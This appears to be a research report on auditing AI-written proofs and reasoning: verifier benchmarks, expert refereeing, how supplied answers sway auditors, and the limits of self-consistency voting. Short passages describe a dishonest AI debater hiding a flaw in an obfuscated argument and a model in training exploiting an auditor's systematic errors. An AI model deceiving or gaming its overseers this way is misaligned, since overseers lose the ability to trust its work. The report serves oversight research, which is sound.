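In ProcessBench, an older test, a verifier must find the first wrong step in solutions that mostly end in a short answer. Pandit and colleagues made a harder test from 200 solutions that GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote for 80 recent olympiad problems. Most of the problems require a proof or another open-ended response. Annotators found only 42 of the 200 solutions free of errors.

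Scores fell sharply. They are on a 100-point scale that rewards both finding the first error and passing clean solutions. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, one of the best process reward models, dropped from 78.3 on ProcessBench to 37.3, and Llama-3.3-70B dropped from 58.0 to 2.5. Llama passed 41 of the 42 clean solutions but identified the first wrong step in only 2 of the 158 flawed ones.

The table shows how five generative verifiers did when they judged every step of a solution and flagged the solution if they found any step wrong. None of them saw a reference answer. The counts are calculated from Pandit and colleagues' percentages.

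| Auditor | Clean solutions passed (of 42) | Flawed solutions passed (of 158) | Share of passed solutions that were clean |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 36 | 10 | 78% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 34 | 15 | 69% |
| gpt-oss-120B | 37 | 32 | 54% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 41 | 65 | 39% |
| GPT-4.1 | 41 | 126 | 25% |

Overall, 21% of the solutions were clean. Among those GPT-5 passed, 78% were clean, but a pass from GPT-4.1 was almost no evidence that a solution was clean, because GPT-4.1 passed nearly everything. Testing the auditors only on clean solutions would have hidden this. These models date from 2025 and newer ones should do better, but this is a reason to measure any auditor on a calibration set with plenty of flawed solutions.

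Weak auditors mostly err by accepting flawed steps. Pandit and colleagues looked at the verdicts of Seed-OSS-36B, an open model from ByteDance. It accepted a step in which Gemini 2.5 Pro had proved an equality at a single point and then treated it as true everywhere. It also accepted a step in another solution where Claude Sonnet 4 had left out a branch of a case analysis.

Even a good auditor may recognize that a solution is flawed without finding the error. GPT-5 flagged 148 of the 158 flawed solutions, but when asked directly for the first wrong step, it named the right one in only 99. *The Hidden Signal of Verifier Strictness* (2026) treats naming the wrong step in a flawed solution and rejecting an error-free solution as separate kinds of mistake, and an evaluator should record them separately too. If the named step is correct, the solution may still have an error elsewhere.

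Research papers are even harder to check. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) collects 100 mathematics papers whose authors later disclosed 109 errors. GPT-5.4 mini missed roughly 40% of these errors even after eight attempts at each paper. It also raised several other objections per paper, some of which may be correct, since the papers' authors disclosed only the errors they knew about.

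### How much to check at a time, and how often

An auditor who reads a whole proof has to keep track of a long chain of assumptions, while one who sees a single step may not know which assumptions it relies on. Barkallah and colleagues' method is a compromise between the two, in which a model first rewrites the proof as modules, each with its premises, conclusion and the argument connecting them. The model then checks each module separately, taking the conclusions of earlier modules as given. No module may depend, even indirectly, on its own conclusion, because the proof would then be circular. The rewriting can change the argument, so the model can also compare the new version with the original and repair any differences.

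One olympiad solution proved that a set could not contain both a number d and its negative, −d. A later step treated this as meaning that all the non-zero numbers in the set had the same sign, but the set {1, −2} satisfies the first statement and not the second. The model caught the error when the earlier result was written out beside the later step.

Barkallah and colleagues also tried the method on 16 research-level proofs in which expert referees had found 24 errors. In a single run, GPT-5.5 found 66% of the errors when it checked modules and 54% when it read the whole proof. In both cases, about a quarter of the errors it reported matched none that the referees had found. Sixteen proofs is a small sample, but checking modules also helped on the papers with known errors. On Hard2Verify, checking modules did better than checking individual steps, whether the steps were checked alone or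 with the full solution for context.

Running the audit several times and rejecting a proof if any run finds an error catches more errors but also raises more false alarms. The gain can be small. On the refereed proofs, repeated runs raised the share of errors found from 66% to only 71%, whereas two runs would have found 88% if the misses had been independent. The model evidently kept missing the same errors. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) distinguishes an auditor's random errors from its systematic ones, which are tied to some feature of the text under review, such as its layout or a certain word. A model in training can learn to exploit systematic errors but not random ones.

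Pandit and colleagues found that longer reasoning helped a model judge steps more than extra votes did. When gpt-oss-20B reasoned at length, its score for judging steps rose from 59.7 to 70.9. A majority vote among up to 16 verdicts, each reached after brief reasoning, was barely better than a single such verdict.

### The arithmetic of length

Suppose each step in an argument has a 1% chance of being wrong, independently of the others. In a 100-step argument, the chance that every step is right is then 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37%. Raising that chance to 90% would require an error rate of about 0.1% per step. If the conclusion depends on only 20 of the 100 steps, errors in the other 80 do not affect it, and at a 1% error rate all 20 are right 82% of the time.

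False alarms build up in the same way. An auditor who wrongly flags 1% of sound steps will flag at least one step in 63% of flawless 100-step arguments.

Suppose this auditor also catches 80% of wrong steps. In a 100-step argument with one wrong step, it raises on average 0.8 correct flags and 0.99 false ones, so a flag is slightly more likely to be false than correct. The absence of flags is more informative, since 82% of unflagged arguments are wholly sound, compared with 37% of all arguments. But only 16% of arguments get no flags, so an evaluator who rejects every flagged argument will have very few left. A flag should therefore lead to a closer look at the step. Barkallah and colleagues have a model review the flags before giving a verdict, and their method did worse without this review.

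These calculations assume independence, which is only roughly true. GPT-5 wrongly flagged 5.65% of the correct steps in Hard2Verify, whose solutions average 9.3 steps. If those false alarms had fallen at random, it would have passed about 58% of the error-free solutions, but it passed 86%. The false alarms may cluster in solutions that also contain real errors, or the error-free solutions may be shorter. An evaluator should therefore test an auditor on whole arguments of about the length it will have to check, instead of extrapolating from its error rate per step.

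### What experts find in AI proofs

In the First Proof project, mathematicians test AI systems on problems from their own research that they have solved but not published. The first round, an informal one, ran in February 2026. OpenAI's chief scientist said that six of the company's ten solutions had a high chance of being correct, and mathematicians soon pointed to possible holes in at least one of them. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) acknowledges that "correctness is hard to establish without expert review". According to the Harvard Mathematics Department, the organisers found some of the solutions nearly impossible to vet.

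In the second round, described in *First Proof Second Batch*, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) ran the tests themselves and recruited 30 expert referees. Four systems produced 39 solutions, and at least two referees read each one without knowing which system had written it. A solution passed if it was essentially flawless or needed only minor revisions. Referees counted an error as minor if they would trust a competent mathematician to fix it without checking the correction themselves. This test is useful for any audit because it separates small mistakes from gaps in the argument.

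On 7 of the 10 problems, at least one system passed. No system made substantial progress on one of the others, a problem in metric geometry. The referees repeatedly found that solutions were detailed on the routine parts and too brief on the hardest steps, sometimes citing "standard arguments" or a paper that did not contain the claimed result. An auditor with little time should check those steps first.

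Some failures involved the whole strategy. One solution tried to prove that a certain mathematical structure does not exist, when it does. Another relied on a theorem that was essentially the statement it had to prove. In their own work with the referees' reports, Barkallah and colleagues added an initial check that the proof addresses the question asked.

By October the best systems had improved. First Proof (2026) reported that ProofCouncil, a system that calls several models and checks their work, solved 9 of 10 new problems, and that GPT-6 Astra on its own solved 7. A system built on the open model Kimi K3 solved none, and all its solutions contained major errors. Wrong solutions could now earn negative scores. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) notes that this counts the burden of reading an incorrect proof as part of the result. It also warns against pooling the two rounds, because the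 problems and the scoring changed.

The First Proof referees judged solutions to problems that somebody had already solved. In Google DeepMind's *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, Feng and colleagues (2026) worked on 700 problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős that a public database listed as open. Their system, Aletheia, writes, checks and revises proofs in ordinary language. Mathematicians graded 200 of the candidate solutions that had passed Aletheia's own check.

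| Experts' finding | Candidates |
|---|---|
| Fundamentally flawed | 137 |
| Correct, but for an unintended reading of the problem | 50 |
| Correct for the problem Erdős meant | 13 |

Only 6.5% of the candidates survived. Five problems had apparently new solutions, and eight turned out to have been solved already in the literature. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) gives a slightly lower count of four open problems solved autonomously. An audit that looked only for false steps would pass the 50 candidates in the middle row, because their reasoning was valid but answered the wrong question.

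Later models do much better, but their proofs still need reading. In October 2026, OpenAI released solutions or partial solutions to 372 open problems. Four days later, *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) counted 3 withdrawn proofs and 14 that had needed repairs, together just under 5%. Mathematicians had not had much time to read the rest, so the final figure may well be higher. Leech and colleagues note that repairs are normal in mathematics at this level. About 42% of the solutions came with complete proofs that a computer can check.

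### Reasoning that is not deductive

Forecasts, diagnoses and research plans rarely break into steps that are simply valid or invalid. An auditor can still check each factual premise, but it is harder to judge whether the reasoning omits another explanation or whether the stated confidence is higher than the evidence supports, and reasonable people may disagree. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026) reports a similar difficulty with models that operate a computer. Automatic checkers agreed with people less often about whether a model had gone about a task properly than about whether it had succeeded.

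*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models could judge research ideas by asking them to choose the better one in each of 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals. The best model matched experts' labels 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for people. The experts' labels are uncertain, so even a very good judge would fall short of 100%.

With 92 pairs, a judge who guesses will score between about 40% and 60% in 19 tests out of 20. The best model's score was at the edge of that range. In November, Sarah Wang reran the test with three newer models. Two scored near chance, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it. These models are far better at mathematics than their predecessors, so an auditor's record on proofs is weak evidence of how well it judges a research plan. *TASTE* tests how well models choose between whole proposals, not how well they audit individual steps,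 but an evaluator would need evidence from a suitable calibration set before relying on a model for either task.

### Flaws that nobody can locate

Sometimes an auditor has good reason to think an argument is wrong but cannot find the faulty step. Barnes and Christiano (2020) called this the obfuscated arguments problem in *Debate update*. They were studying debate, a method in which two AI systems argue for opposing answers in front of a judge who knows less than they do. If one system gives a long argument, the other picks out the step it thinks is false. The two systems then argue about that step, splitting it into smaller claims until they reach one the judge can check. The judge never has to audit the whole argument, but the method works only if the opponent can find the flaw.

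Factoring shows how auditing individual steps can fail. Suppose a dishonest debater claims that a 600-digit number is prime when it is the product of two large primes. A quick test can show that the number is not prime without revealing either factor. To defend the claim, the debater divides the possible factors up to the number's square root into a million ranges and asserts that each range contains no factor. Exactly one of those million assertions is false, but there is no published method for finding it in a reasonable time. An auditor who examines any single assertion will rightly think it almost certain to be true.

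The opponent could tell the judge that there must be a mistake somewhere. But the judge cannot simply accept this objection, because a dishonest opponent could say the same about any long and honest argument. Finding no false step is therefore weak evidence that an argument is sound if it has many steps that the auditor could only judge to be probably true.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) proposes a remedy in which one system, the prover, splits its claim into smaller ones. A second system, the estimator, gives each smaller claim a probability of being true, without having to say which is false. The prover then challenges one of these probabilities as too high or too low, and the two repeat the process on that claim. In the factoring example, the estimator could give each range a one-in-a-million chance of containing a factor.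 Over a million ranges, those small doubts are enough to undermine the conclusion. To win, the prover would have to show that one of the estimates is badly wrong, which is difficult if it cannot locate the factor either.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, an honest system can win such a debate without much more computing power than its opponent. One assumption is that the conclusion does not change much when the probabilities of the smaller claims change slightly. An honest proof that a number is prime would not meet that condition if it relied on a million separate ranges, so the prover would have to find another argument.

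## How a supplied answer distorts an audit

An auditor's published score can be a poor measure of how well it evaluates an argument. Many tests give the auditor the reference answer along with the solution. Even without the reference answer, an auditor may solve the problem itself and check whether its answer matches the solution's. An evaluator without ground truth has no reference answer to supply, and the question may be too hard for the auditor to solve.

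The physics study by Yeadon and colleagues shows how much an auditor can gain from comparing answers. An auditor that read no reasoning and flagged a solution only when its final answer differed from the reference would catch the 83 solutions with wrong answers, miss the 24 flawed solutions with correct answers, and pass all 130 solutions without flaws. Its sensitivity would be 78% and its specificity 100%, for a balanced accuracy (the average of the two) of 0.888, compared with 0.5 for guessing. None of the eight AI models tested as auditors did as well without being given the reference answer.

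### Labelling the errors

Annotators looked for the earliest numbered step that contained a false statement about the problem, the physics, the mathematics or the solution's own earlier reasoning. A false statement counted even if the model later corrected it. Trying an approach and dropping it did not count, and neither did stating a claim without deriving it, unless the claim was false. Annotators could therefore label a solution clean despite gaps in its argument.

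The physicists worked separately from the two AI debaters, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. When the physicists named a false step and the AI debate also produced one, the two steps matched 51.4% of the time, while random choices would match 15.1% of the time. In a pilot study, pairs of human annotators agreed on the exact step 43% of the time, and to within one step 64% of the time. Even a very good auditor would therefore often disagree with the label about where the error is.

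### Eight auditors without the answer

In the answer-blind audit, each model saw the question and the whole numbered solution.

| Auditor | Faulty solutions flagged | Clean solutions passed | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 72.6% | 96.1% | 0.844 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76.9% | 82.2% | 0.795 |
| Kimi K3 | 38.9% | 89.9% | 0.644 |
| Grok 4.3 | 42.6% | 83.7% | 0.632 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 64.8% | 54.3% | 0.595 |
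| Qwen2.5-72B | 34.3% | 73.6% | 0.540 |
| Qwen3-32B | 67.6% | 38.0% | 0.528 |
| DeepSeek V4-Flash | 97.2% | 7.8% | 0.525 |

DeepSeek V4-Flash caught more of the faulty solutions than any other model tested, but only because it flagged nearly every solution. Kimi K3 was run with little reasoning to save money, so its score understates its ability.

Locating the error was harder than noticing that there was one. On average, the auditors named the correct first false step in 26% of the faulty solutions. They missed the error altogether in 38% and flagged the wrong step in the rest.

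### What a trusted answer adds

Yeadon and colleagues then gave the same auditors the reference answer, corrected where the official one was faulty. They told the auditors that this answer was right but warned that a solution reaching it may still contain a false step. The table gives averages over the eight auditors. The middle two rows are approximations calculated from other figures in the paper.

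| | Without the answer | With a trusted answer |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 0.637 | 0.796 |
| Wrong-answer solutions flagged | 65% | 95% |
| Flawed-but-correct solutions flagged | 52% | 44% |
| First false step correctly named | 26% | 38% |

Supplying the answer helped the auditors catch wrong answers, but there is no evidence that it helped them catch bad reasoning behind right ones. The share of such reasoning they caught fell from 52% to 44%. This fall is too uncertain to show that the answer made them worse, since the 95% interval runs from a drop of 20 points to a gain of 3. Among solutions with right answers, where the final answer doesn't reveal a flaw, balanced accuracy barely moved, from 0.586 to 0.597, because the auditors passed more of the clean solutions and more of the flawed ones.

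Even a weak auditor can look strong when it is given the answer. Qwen3-32B was close to guessing without the answer, but flagged 96% of the wrong-answer solutions when given it, almost as many as Fable 5 (99%).

The auditors named the first false step more often once they had the answer. But they also more often flagged a step after the first error, in 35% of faulty solutions, up from 21%. They may have been working backwards from the wrong conclusion, though the experiment does not establish this.

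Ling, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Prediction, Wrong Steps?*, found less benefit. They had four models look for errors in solutions from PRMBench, a test of step checking, with and without the correct answer. Supplying the answer changed how often each model identified the first wrong step by about one percentage point at most. The physics study used different models and problems, so the two results need not conflict, but neither suggests that knowing the answer makes an auditor good at finding errors.

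### Swapping the answer

The comparison above involves different solutions, and those with wrong answers may contain more obvious errors. Yeadon and colleagues therefore kept each solution the same and changed only the answer they presented as correct. They tested seven of the auditors this way.

For 82 solutions with wrong answers, the auditors were told that the wrong answer was correct. The share they flagged was 66 percentage points lower than when they had the true answer, and 39 points lower than when they had no answer. Fable 5, the best auditor without the answer, went from flagging 83% of these solutions to flagging 19%.

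The false answer also made auditors pass solutions whose errors they had already found. In 177 cases, an auditor had named the exact false step when working without an answer. It passed the solution in 2 of those cases when given the true answer and in 98 when given the false one.

The reverse swap gave auditors 50 clean solutions, along with a wrong answer presented as the correct one. Each wrong answer came from another model's attempt at the same question. The share flagged rose by 58 percentage points. In 165 of the 199 new flags, the auditor blamed a step in the middle of the solution instead of its conclusion. An evaluator reading these reports would see an objection to a specific step and might not suspect that the mismatch in answers had caused it.

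Yeadon and colleagues point out that relying on a reliable answer can be rational. A wrong conclusion shows that a deductive argument contains an error somewhere, and most solutions with right answers in this study contained no errors. An auditor unsure about a step therefore has good reason to doubt its objection when told that the answer is right. But a correct answer does not make a false equation true, and the instructions asked for any false step, so a matching answer is a poor reason to drop a well-founded objection. The evaluator cannot treat a score achieved with the answer supplied as a measure of how well the auditor checks arguments.

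The experiment used deliberately false answers, so it measures how easily a supplied answer sways an auditor, not how often the auditor would go wrong with a reliable answer key. But answer keys do contain mistakes, as some official answers in this study did. If a model gives the same wrong answer as the key, an auditor who sees the key is likely to approve the reasoning.

### What the 24 flaws did

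Yeadon and colleagues sorted the errors in the flawed-but-correct solutions by their role in the argument. The percentages are again averages over the eight auditors.

| Role of the error | Solutions | Flagged without the answer | Flagged with the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| In an attempt the model abandoned or repaired | 8 | 45% | 36% |
| In a claim the answer did not need | 7 | 45% | 38% |
| In a calculation, without changing the result | 7 | 57% | 55% |
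| Load-bearing | 2 | 88% | 56% |

In one of the harmless calculations, the model included a wrong factor that could only be 1 or −1. The factor appeared twice, so the two copies multiplied to 1 and the result did not change.

One error that the model's argument depended on was in the violin question described earlier. The model correctly answered that a resonance frequency goes down, but it argued from the amplitude instead of the frequency.

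An auditor who only compares answers sees "down" in both places and has nothing to object to, but one who reads the argument can notice that it concerns the wrong quantity. The model's reasoning would give the wrong answer for a simple weight on a spring. With a stiffer spring, the same driving force produces a smaller vibration at resonance, but the frequency goes up.

The other error that the model's answer depended on came in a question about a theory with extra dimensions, which asked how many of certain eigenvalues lie below 14. The model claimed that the non-zero ones come in identical pairs, but the first two are about 11.79 and 11.85. Both are below 14, so with the zero eigenvalue they still give the model's answer of three. If the question had asked how many lie below 11.8, the right answer would have been two, but the model's reasoning would have given an odd number because it counts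 the zero eigenvalue once and the others in pairs.

Two solutions are too few to show how often auditors miss errors that a right answer depends on. Missing the other 22 errors would do little harm to an evaluator who cares only whether the answer is right. It is more worrying that auditors who weren't given the answer passed about a third of the solutions with wrong answers.

There are other reasons for caution about the 24. The lead author had to settle the label for 16 of them. The people and models that labeled the solutions also knew the reference answers, which may have led them to overlook subtle errors in solutions with correct final answers. The swap experiment does not depend much on these labels, since the two sets of annotators agreed in 95.6% of cases on whether the final answer was correct. All the solutions were in physics, and none came from a model trying to deceive an auditor.

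### Auditors that find the answer themselves

An auditor can still judge the conclusion when the reference answer is withheld. In *An Enigma of Artificial Reason*, Sun, Yeo and colleagues (2026) took school and competition mathematics problems with sound solutions and damaged the reasoning but kept the answer. They shuffled the steps, deleted an essential one, removed a premise from the problem or replaced the argument with a circular one. The nine models they tested could solve at least 94.7% of the original problems. As auditors, the models caught between 25% (OpenAI's o1) and 83% (Claude Fable 5) of the damaged solutions, with GPT-5 at 52%.

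One problem asked how many trucks a boy has if he has 60 cars and trucks in total and twice as many cars as trucks. The damaged solution cited a "Principle of Quantifiable Equilibrium" and stated that the answer must be 20. GPT-6 Astra gave the solution full marks and credited it with reasoning equivalent to t + 2t = 60, which was not in the solution.

People showed a smaller gap between solving and grading. Among 195 adults working on the easier problems, accuracy was 81% when solving and 75% when grading damaged solutions. But their grading was close to chance when a solution was missing an essential step, and a grader might reasonably forgive a missing step in an easy problem. Some of the models' failures may have the same explanation.

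Sun and colleagues also added one to the final answer in damaged solutions that four open models had wrongly passed. The models then rejected 50% to 87% of them. They may have done so only because the answer was now wrong, so this does not prove that they had detected the original flaw, but it does show how much their approval had depended on the answer.

Taşaltı, Hüdaverdi and Semedo (2026), in *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?*, tested the kind of judge that Wen and colleagues used to measure sound reasoning during training. They took 720 correctly answered solutions to mathematics problems in English, Turkish and Portuguese and made four altered copies of each. The table shows how often three auditors approved each version. R1-distill is the model that Wen and colleagues used.

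| Version | DeepSeek V4-Flash | Qwen3.6 | R1-distill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 93% | 98% | 90% |
| One number changed in the middle | 93% | 98% | 92% |
| Last quarter of the reasoning deleted | 85% | 92% | 87% |
| Final answer changed | 18% | 34% | 71% |
| Final answer changed everywhere it appears | 25% | 54% | 62% |

Changing the answer made a large difference, at least for the first two auditors, but changing a number in the reasoning made no measurable difference. These two auditors were also more likely to approve a wrong answer when the same wrong number appeared throughout the solution, even though that version contained more false statements. They seem to have been checking whether the reasoning and the answer agreed. R1-distill approved most wrong answers whether or not the reasoning matched them.

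Taşaltı and colleagues did not check by hand whether each changed number affected later steps, so some of the planted errors may have been trivial. The auditors also did catch some flaws. Qwen3.6 rejected 38% of right answers from older models like the one Wen and colleagues trained, compared with 5% from newer ones. Still, the rise in sound reasoning that Wen and colleagues reported is less certain when their judge misses errors like these.

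An auditor that re-solves a problem is useful only if it can solve that problem. Without a reference answer, AI judges agree with human experts mainly on questions the judges can answer themselves. Ren and colleagues likewise found that their detector missed shortcuts on problems that the judging models could not solve. Calibrating an auditor on questions it can easily solve will therefore overstate how well it audits questions it cannot solve.

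### Editing only the answer line

Some automatic detectors estimate whether an answer is wrong by comparing several responses to the same question. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (Zollicoffer, Vu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether such detectors use the reasoning. One test replaced the final answer in every response with the right one, and the other deleted the lines announcing the answer. Neither edit changed the reasoning, or the original labels marking each response as right or wrong.

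A detector's score is how often it ranks a wrong response as more suspicious than a right one, so guessing scores 50%. RACE, a detector meant to assess reasoning as well as answers, scored 59% on one model's responses to hard science questions when the answer lines were missing. When every response carried the right answer, it scored 24%, which means it usually ranked the originally right responses as more suspicious. On a different task with the same model, it scored 55% without the answer lines and 76% with the right answer inserted.

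A detector that only counts matching answers must score 50% once all the answers are the same, so the test is more informative for methods like RACE. Zollicoffer and colleagues propose an alternative that tracks features such as hedging words and the length of steps. It was much more stable, partly because it ignores the answer line by design, but its scores ranged from 45% to 84% depending on the task and model. It does not check whether any step is valid, and the researchers say that passing their tests does not show that a detector checks this.

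### Explanations written to fit an answer

Knowing the answer can also affect the model that writes the reasoning. *Can LLMs Reconstruct Why an Answer Is Correct?* (2026) gave models questions that require combining several facts, along with the correct answers, and asked them to explain why each answer was right. The explanations often failed to match the reference reasoning, even on questions the model could answer without help. Common faults were missing facts, flawed reasoning and irrelevant additions. Supplying the supporting evidence helped substantially on one set of questions, but the improvement on the other was smaller and less consistent.

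An explanation can differ from the reference and still be valid, so a mismatch is not always an error. But these models were explaining correct answers, whereas an evaluator without ground truth who asks a model to justify a proposed answer cannot be sure that the answer is correct. The justification needs its own audit, and its existence is not further evidence for the answer.

### Auditing first and comparing answers afterwards

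The auditor should begin with only the question and the reasoning, and commit to a verdict before seeing any other answer. The verdict should include whether there is an error, the first false step if there is one, and how confident the auditor is. The evaluator should then reveal what another model or an expert concluded. The auditor can revise its verdict, but the evaluator should keep both versions.

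Yeadon and colleagues tested this order by revealing the trusted answer after the auditors' first verdict. The auditors then located the error in 42% of faulty solutions, compared with 38% when they had the answer from the start. But when a solution reached the right answer through flawed reasoning, seeing that answer also made them withdraw some correct objections, which their first verdicts preserve. This effect remained after accounting for the changes they made when simply asked to reconsider.

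When nobody knows the answer, the evaluator should not present a second opinion as correct. If two answers conflict, at least one is wrong, but the conflict does not show which. An auditor that records its objections before seeing the second answer is less able to invent an objection to explain the disagreement.

The same order applies when measuring an auditor on a calibration set. The evaluator knows the answers but should withhold them from the auditor, and should report results separately for solutions with right and wrong answers. Separating the questions the auditor can solve from those it cannot also helps. The results should include how often the auditor notices an error and how often it names the step where the error occurs.

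Two inexpensive checks can show whether an auditor relies on the supplied answer. One is to plant errors in the reasoning of solutions with correct answers and see whether the auditor's approval rate falls. Taşaltı and colleagues suggest using several hundred solutions. The other is to repeat the swap experiment on a sample. If changing only the supplied answer changes the auditor's verdict, its score when given the true answer doesn't show how well it will do on questions where no true answer is available.

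## Asking again and asking other models

An evaluator without a reference answer can still ask the same model again or ask other models. Language models choose each piece of text partly at random, so repeated attempts at a question can end in different answers. Self-consistency is the share of these attempts that agree with the most common answer. If 14 of 20 attempts give 56, self-consistency is 70%. Majority voting takes the most common answer as the final one, even if fewer than half the attempts gave it.

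Asking again and asking other models both assume that right answers are more likely than wrong ones to agree. In *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, Zhang, Gondara and Novikova (2026) trace this assumption to the work by Wang and colleagues that introduced the method. Different lines of reasoning may reach a hard problem's one right answer, while mistakes lead to different answers.

Suppose a model gets a question right 40% of the time. If its other attempts are spread evenly over ten wrong answers, each wrong answer comes up 6% of the time, and a vote among many attempts will almost certainly pick the right one. But if a single wrong answer comes up 45% of the time, that answer will almost certainly win the vote. More attempts then make the vote less likely to be right, and the evaluator would do better to ask only once.

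Bahuguna (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, had two small models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B, attempt each of the 198 questions in GPQA-Diamond 64 times. Voting among the attempts lowered the chance of a right answer on 56.6% of the questions for Qwen and 65.7% for Llama. Overall accuracy still rose slightly, from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama, because voting helped a lot on some of the other questions. A question counts as harmed whether its chance of a right answer fell from 5% to zero or from 45% to zero.

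Some errors are the same every time. A pupil who reduces fractions by striking out shared digits will always turn 13/32 into 1/2, so asking again shows only that the pupil is using a consistent method.

### Varying the question

The evaluator can try to break up such errors by changing the wording of the question but not its meaning:

1. Ask the original question several times, in separate conversations so that no attempt can copy an earlier one.
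2. Reword the question and ask again.
3. If it is multiple choice, shuffle the options, then translate each chosen letter back into the option it stood for.
4. Translate the question into other languages.
5. Put all the answers into the same form, so that 0.5 and 1/2 count as equal, and measure how many agree.

Zhang and colleagues also added irrelevant details, added true background information and reworded the wrong options. They had a second model check that each variant was sound, and it passed 98.8% of them. This check matters because a careless rewording can change the question, and then a different answer may be correct. (Negating a question changes its right answer on purpose, which makes it a test of logical consistency between questions.)

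Shuffling the options in a multiple-choice question shows whether a model keeps choosing the same answer or only the same letter. Kaihua Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, asked GPT-4.1 mini 48 such questions with the options in their original order and in two random orders. The model's most common answer had the same content in all three orders for only 35% of the questions, compared with 56% for the larger GPT-4.1. GPT-4.1 mini's accuracy fell from 50% to 29% when the options were shuffled, though both figures are rough because they come from only 48 questions.

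### How often consistent answers are right

Ding's main study used 265,000 answers that 53 participants in a graduate computer science course had collected from three GPT-4.1 models. The participants took questions from GPQA-Diamond and the AIME and asked each one 50 times. Ding compared self-consistency with whether the most common answer was right. The rank correlation between the two, which would be 0 if they were unrelated and 1 if they always rose together, ranged from 0.20 to 0.59 across twelve combinations of model, prompt and test.

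The table shows results on GPQA-Diamond. "High agreement" means that at least 80% of the attempts gave the same answer. The last column is an approximation calculated from Ding's other figures.

| Model | Results with high agreement | Wrong when agreement was high | Wrong otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | 50% | 50% | 70% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 62% | 36% | 68% |
| GPT-4.1 mini, told to reason step by step | 59% | 28% | 62% |
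| GPT-4.1 | 77% | 48% | 65% |

GPT-4.1 was the most consistent of these models, but accepting only its answers with high agreement would have lowered its error rate only from 52% to 48%. The same filter cut the error rate of GPT-4.1 mini from 42% to 28% when that model reasoned step by step. Ding suggests that the later stages of training can make a model settle on one answer without making that answer more likely to be right, but did not test this.

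In a smaller check with ten attempts at each of 48 questions, Claude Opus 4.7 was wrong on 36% of its high-agreement answers and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 20%. Opus was more consistent but slightly less accurate.

The 48% figure is for a 2025 model answering very hard four-option questions, and the main study included no models trained to reason at length. The participants wrote their own prompts, and nobody recorded the exact model versions. Ding later reran 48 questions on recorded versions. GPT-4.1 again repeated its answers more often than GPT-4.1 mini at the same accuracy, but the sample was too small to confirm that its consistency was a worse guide to whether it was right. A few questions may also have wrong answer keys, which would make a consistently right model look consistently wrong on them.

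Ding's data also show why extra attempts help so little. Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency*, estimated which wrong answers GPT-4.1 models favoured on each question, then simulated independent attempts with those preferences. The simulation reproduced 81% to 93% of the agreement found when the most common answer was wrong on GPQA-Diamond, and 59% to 78% on the AIME. For five open models, it reproduced nearly all of that agreement on both tests. If a model favours a wrong answer to a question, asking it more times gives a more precise estimate of that preference but does not correct it.

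### What reasoning does to the wrong answers

Models that reason at length make fewer mistakes, but their mistakes may be more alike. Comparing a reasoning model with an ordinary one can't show whether reasoning is the cause, because the two usually differ in training as well. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, avoided this problem by using two Qwen3 models, with 8 billion and 32 billion parameters, each with written reasoning switched on and off. The switch doesn't change a model's weights, the numbers set by training.

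Althoubi's collision index is the chance that two wrong answers to the same question, picked at random, are identical. If a model gives n wrong answers, and nₐ of them are the particular answer a, the index is

C = Σ nₐ(nₐ − 1) / n(n − 1),

where the sum runs over the different wrong answers. Suppose a model makes eight attempts and gets three right. If its five wrong answers are all different, the index is 0 and the right answer wins the vote with three votes against one for each of the others. If four of the five are the same, the index is (4 × 3)/(5 × 4) = 0.6, and the wrong answer wins by four votes to three.

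Althoubi compared the two modes on five tests, and the index was higher with reasoning on in all ten comparisons. For the 8-billion-parameter model, it rose from 0.38 to 0.51 on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, and from 0.65 to 0.77 on GPQA-Diamond. Reasoning also changes which questions the model gets wrong, and the harder ones that remain might lead to similar mistakes. Althoubi therefore repeated the comparison using only questions the model got wrong at least twice in each mode. The index rose in nine of the ten comparisons, and the tenth had too few such questions.

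Reasoning also left far fewer questions for voting to get wrong, as the average share on which fewer than half the attempts were right fell from 36.9% to 13.6%. These two effects roughly cancelled out on MATH-500, where voting among eight attempts removed about a quarter of the errors whether or not the models reasoned.

A reasoning model gives better answers, but agreement is slightly worse at identifying its wrong ones. On the four tests other than MATH-500, agreement ranked a right answer above a wrong one about 87% of the time for the smaller Qwen model without reasoning and 81% with it. The gap was similar for the larger model, though it did not appear on every test.

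Althoubi tried seven ways of giving more weight to attempts in which the model seemed more confident. Across eight model configurations and five tests, 280 combinations in all, none reliably beat plain voting. The weighted vote picked the same answer as the plain vote 98.5% of the time. When they differed, the weighted vote was right in only 56.3% of cases.

### Most errors can pass a useful filter

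Zhang and colleagues tested newer models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, on finance. They took 200 questions from each of four sets: two levels of the Chartered Financial Analyst exam, an exam for market technicians, and FinQA, which asks for calculations from financial tables. For each way of changing a question, they compared the model's answer to the original with its answers to three variants. They counted an answer as consistent if the four answers scored at least 0.8 for agreement on a scale from 0 to 1.

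| | Right | Wrong | Total | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Consistent** | 19,579 | 1,213 | 20,792 | 5.8% |
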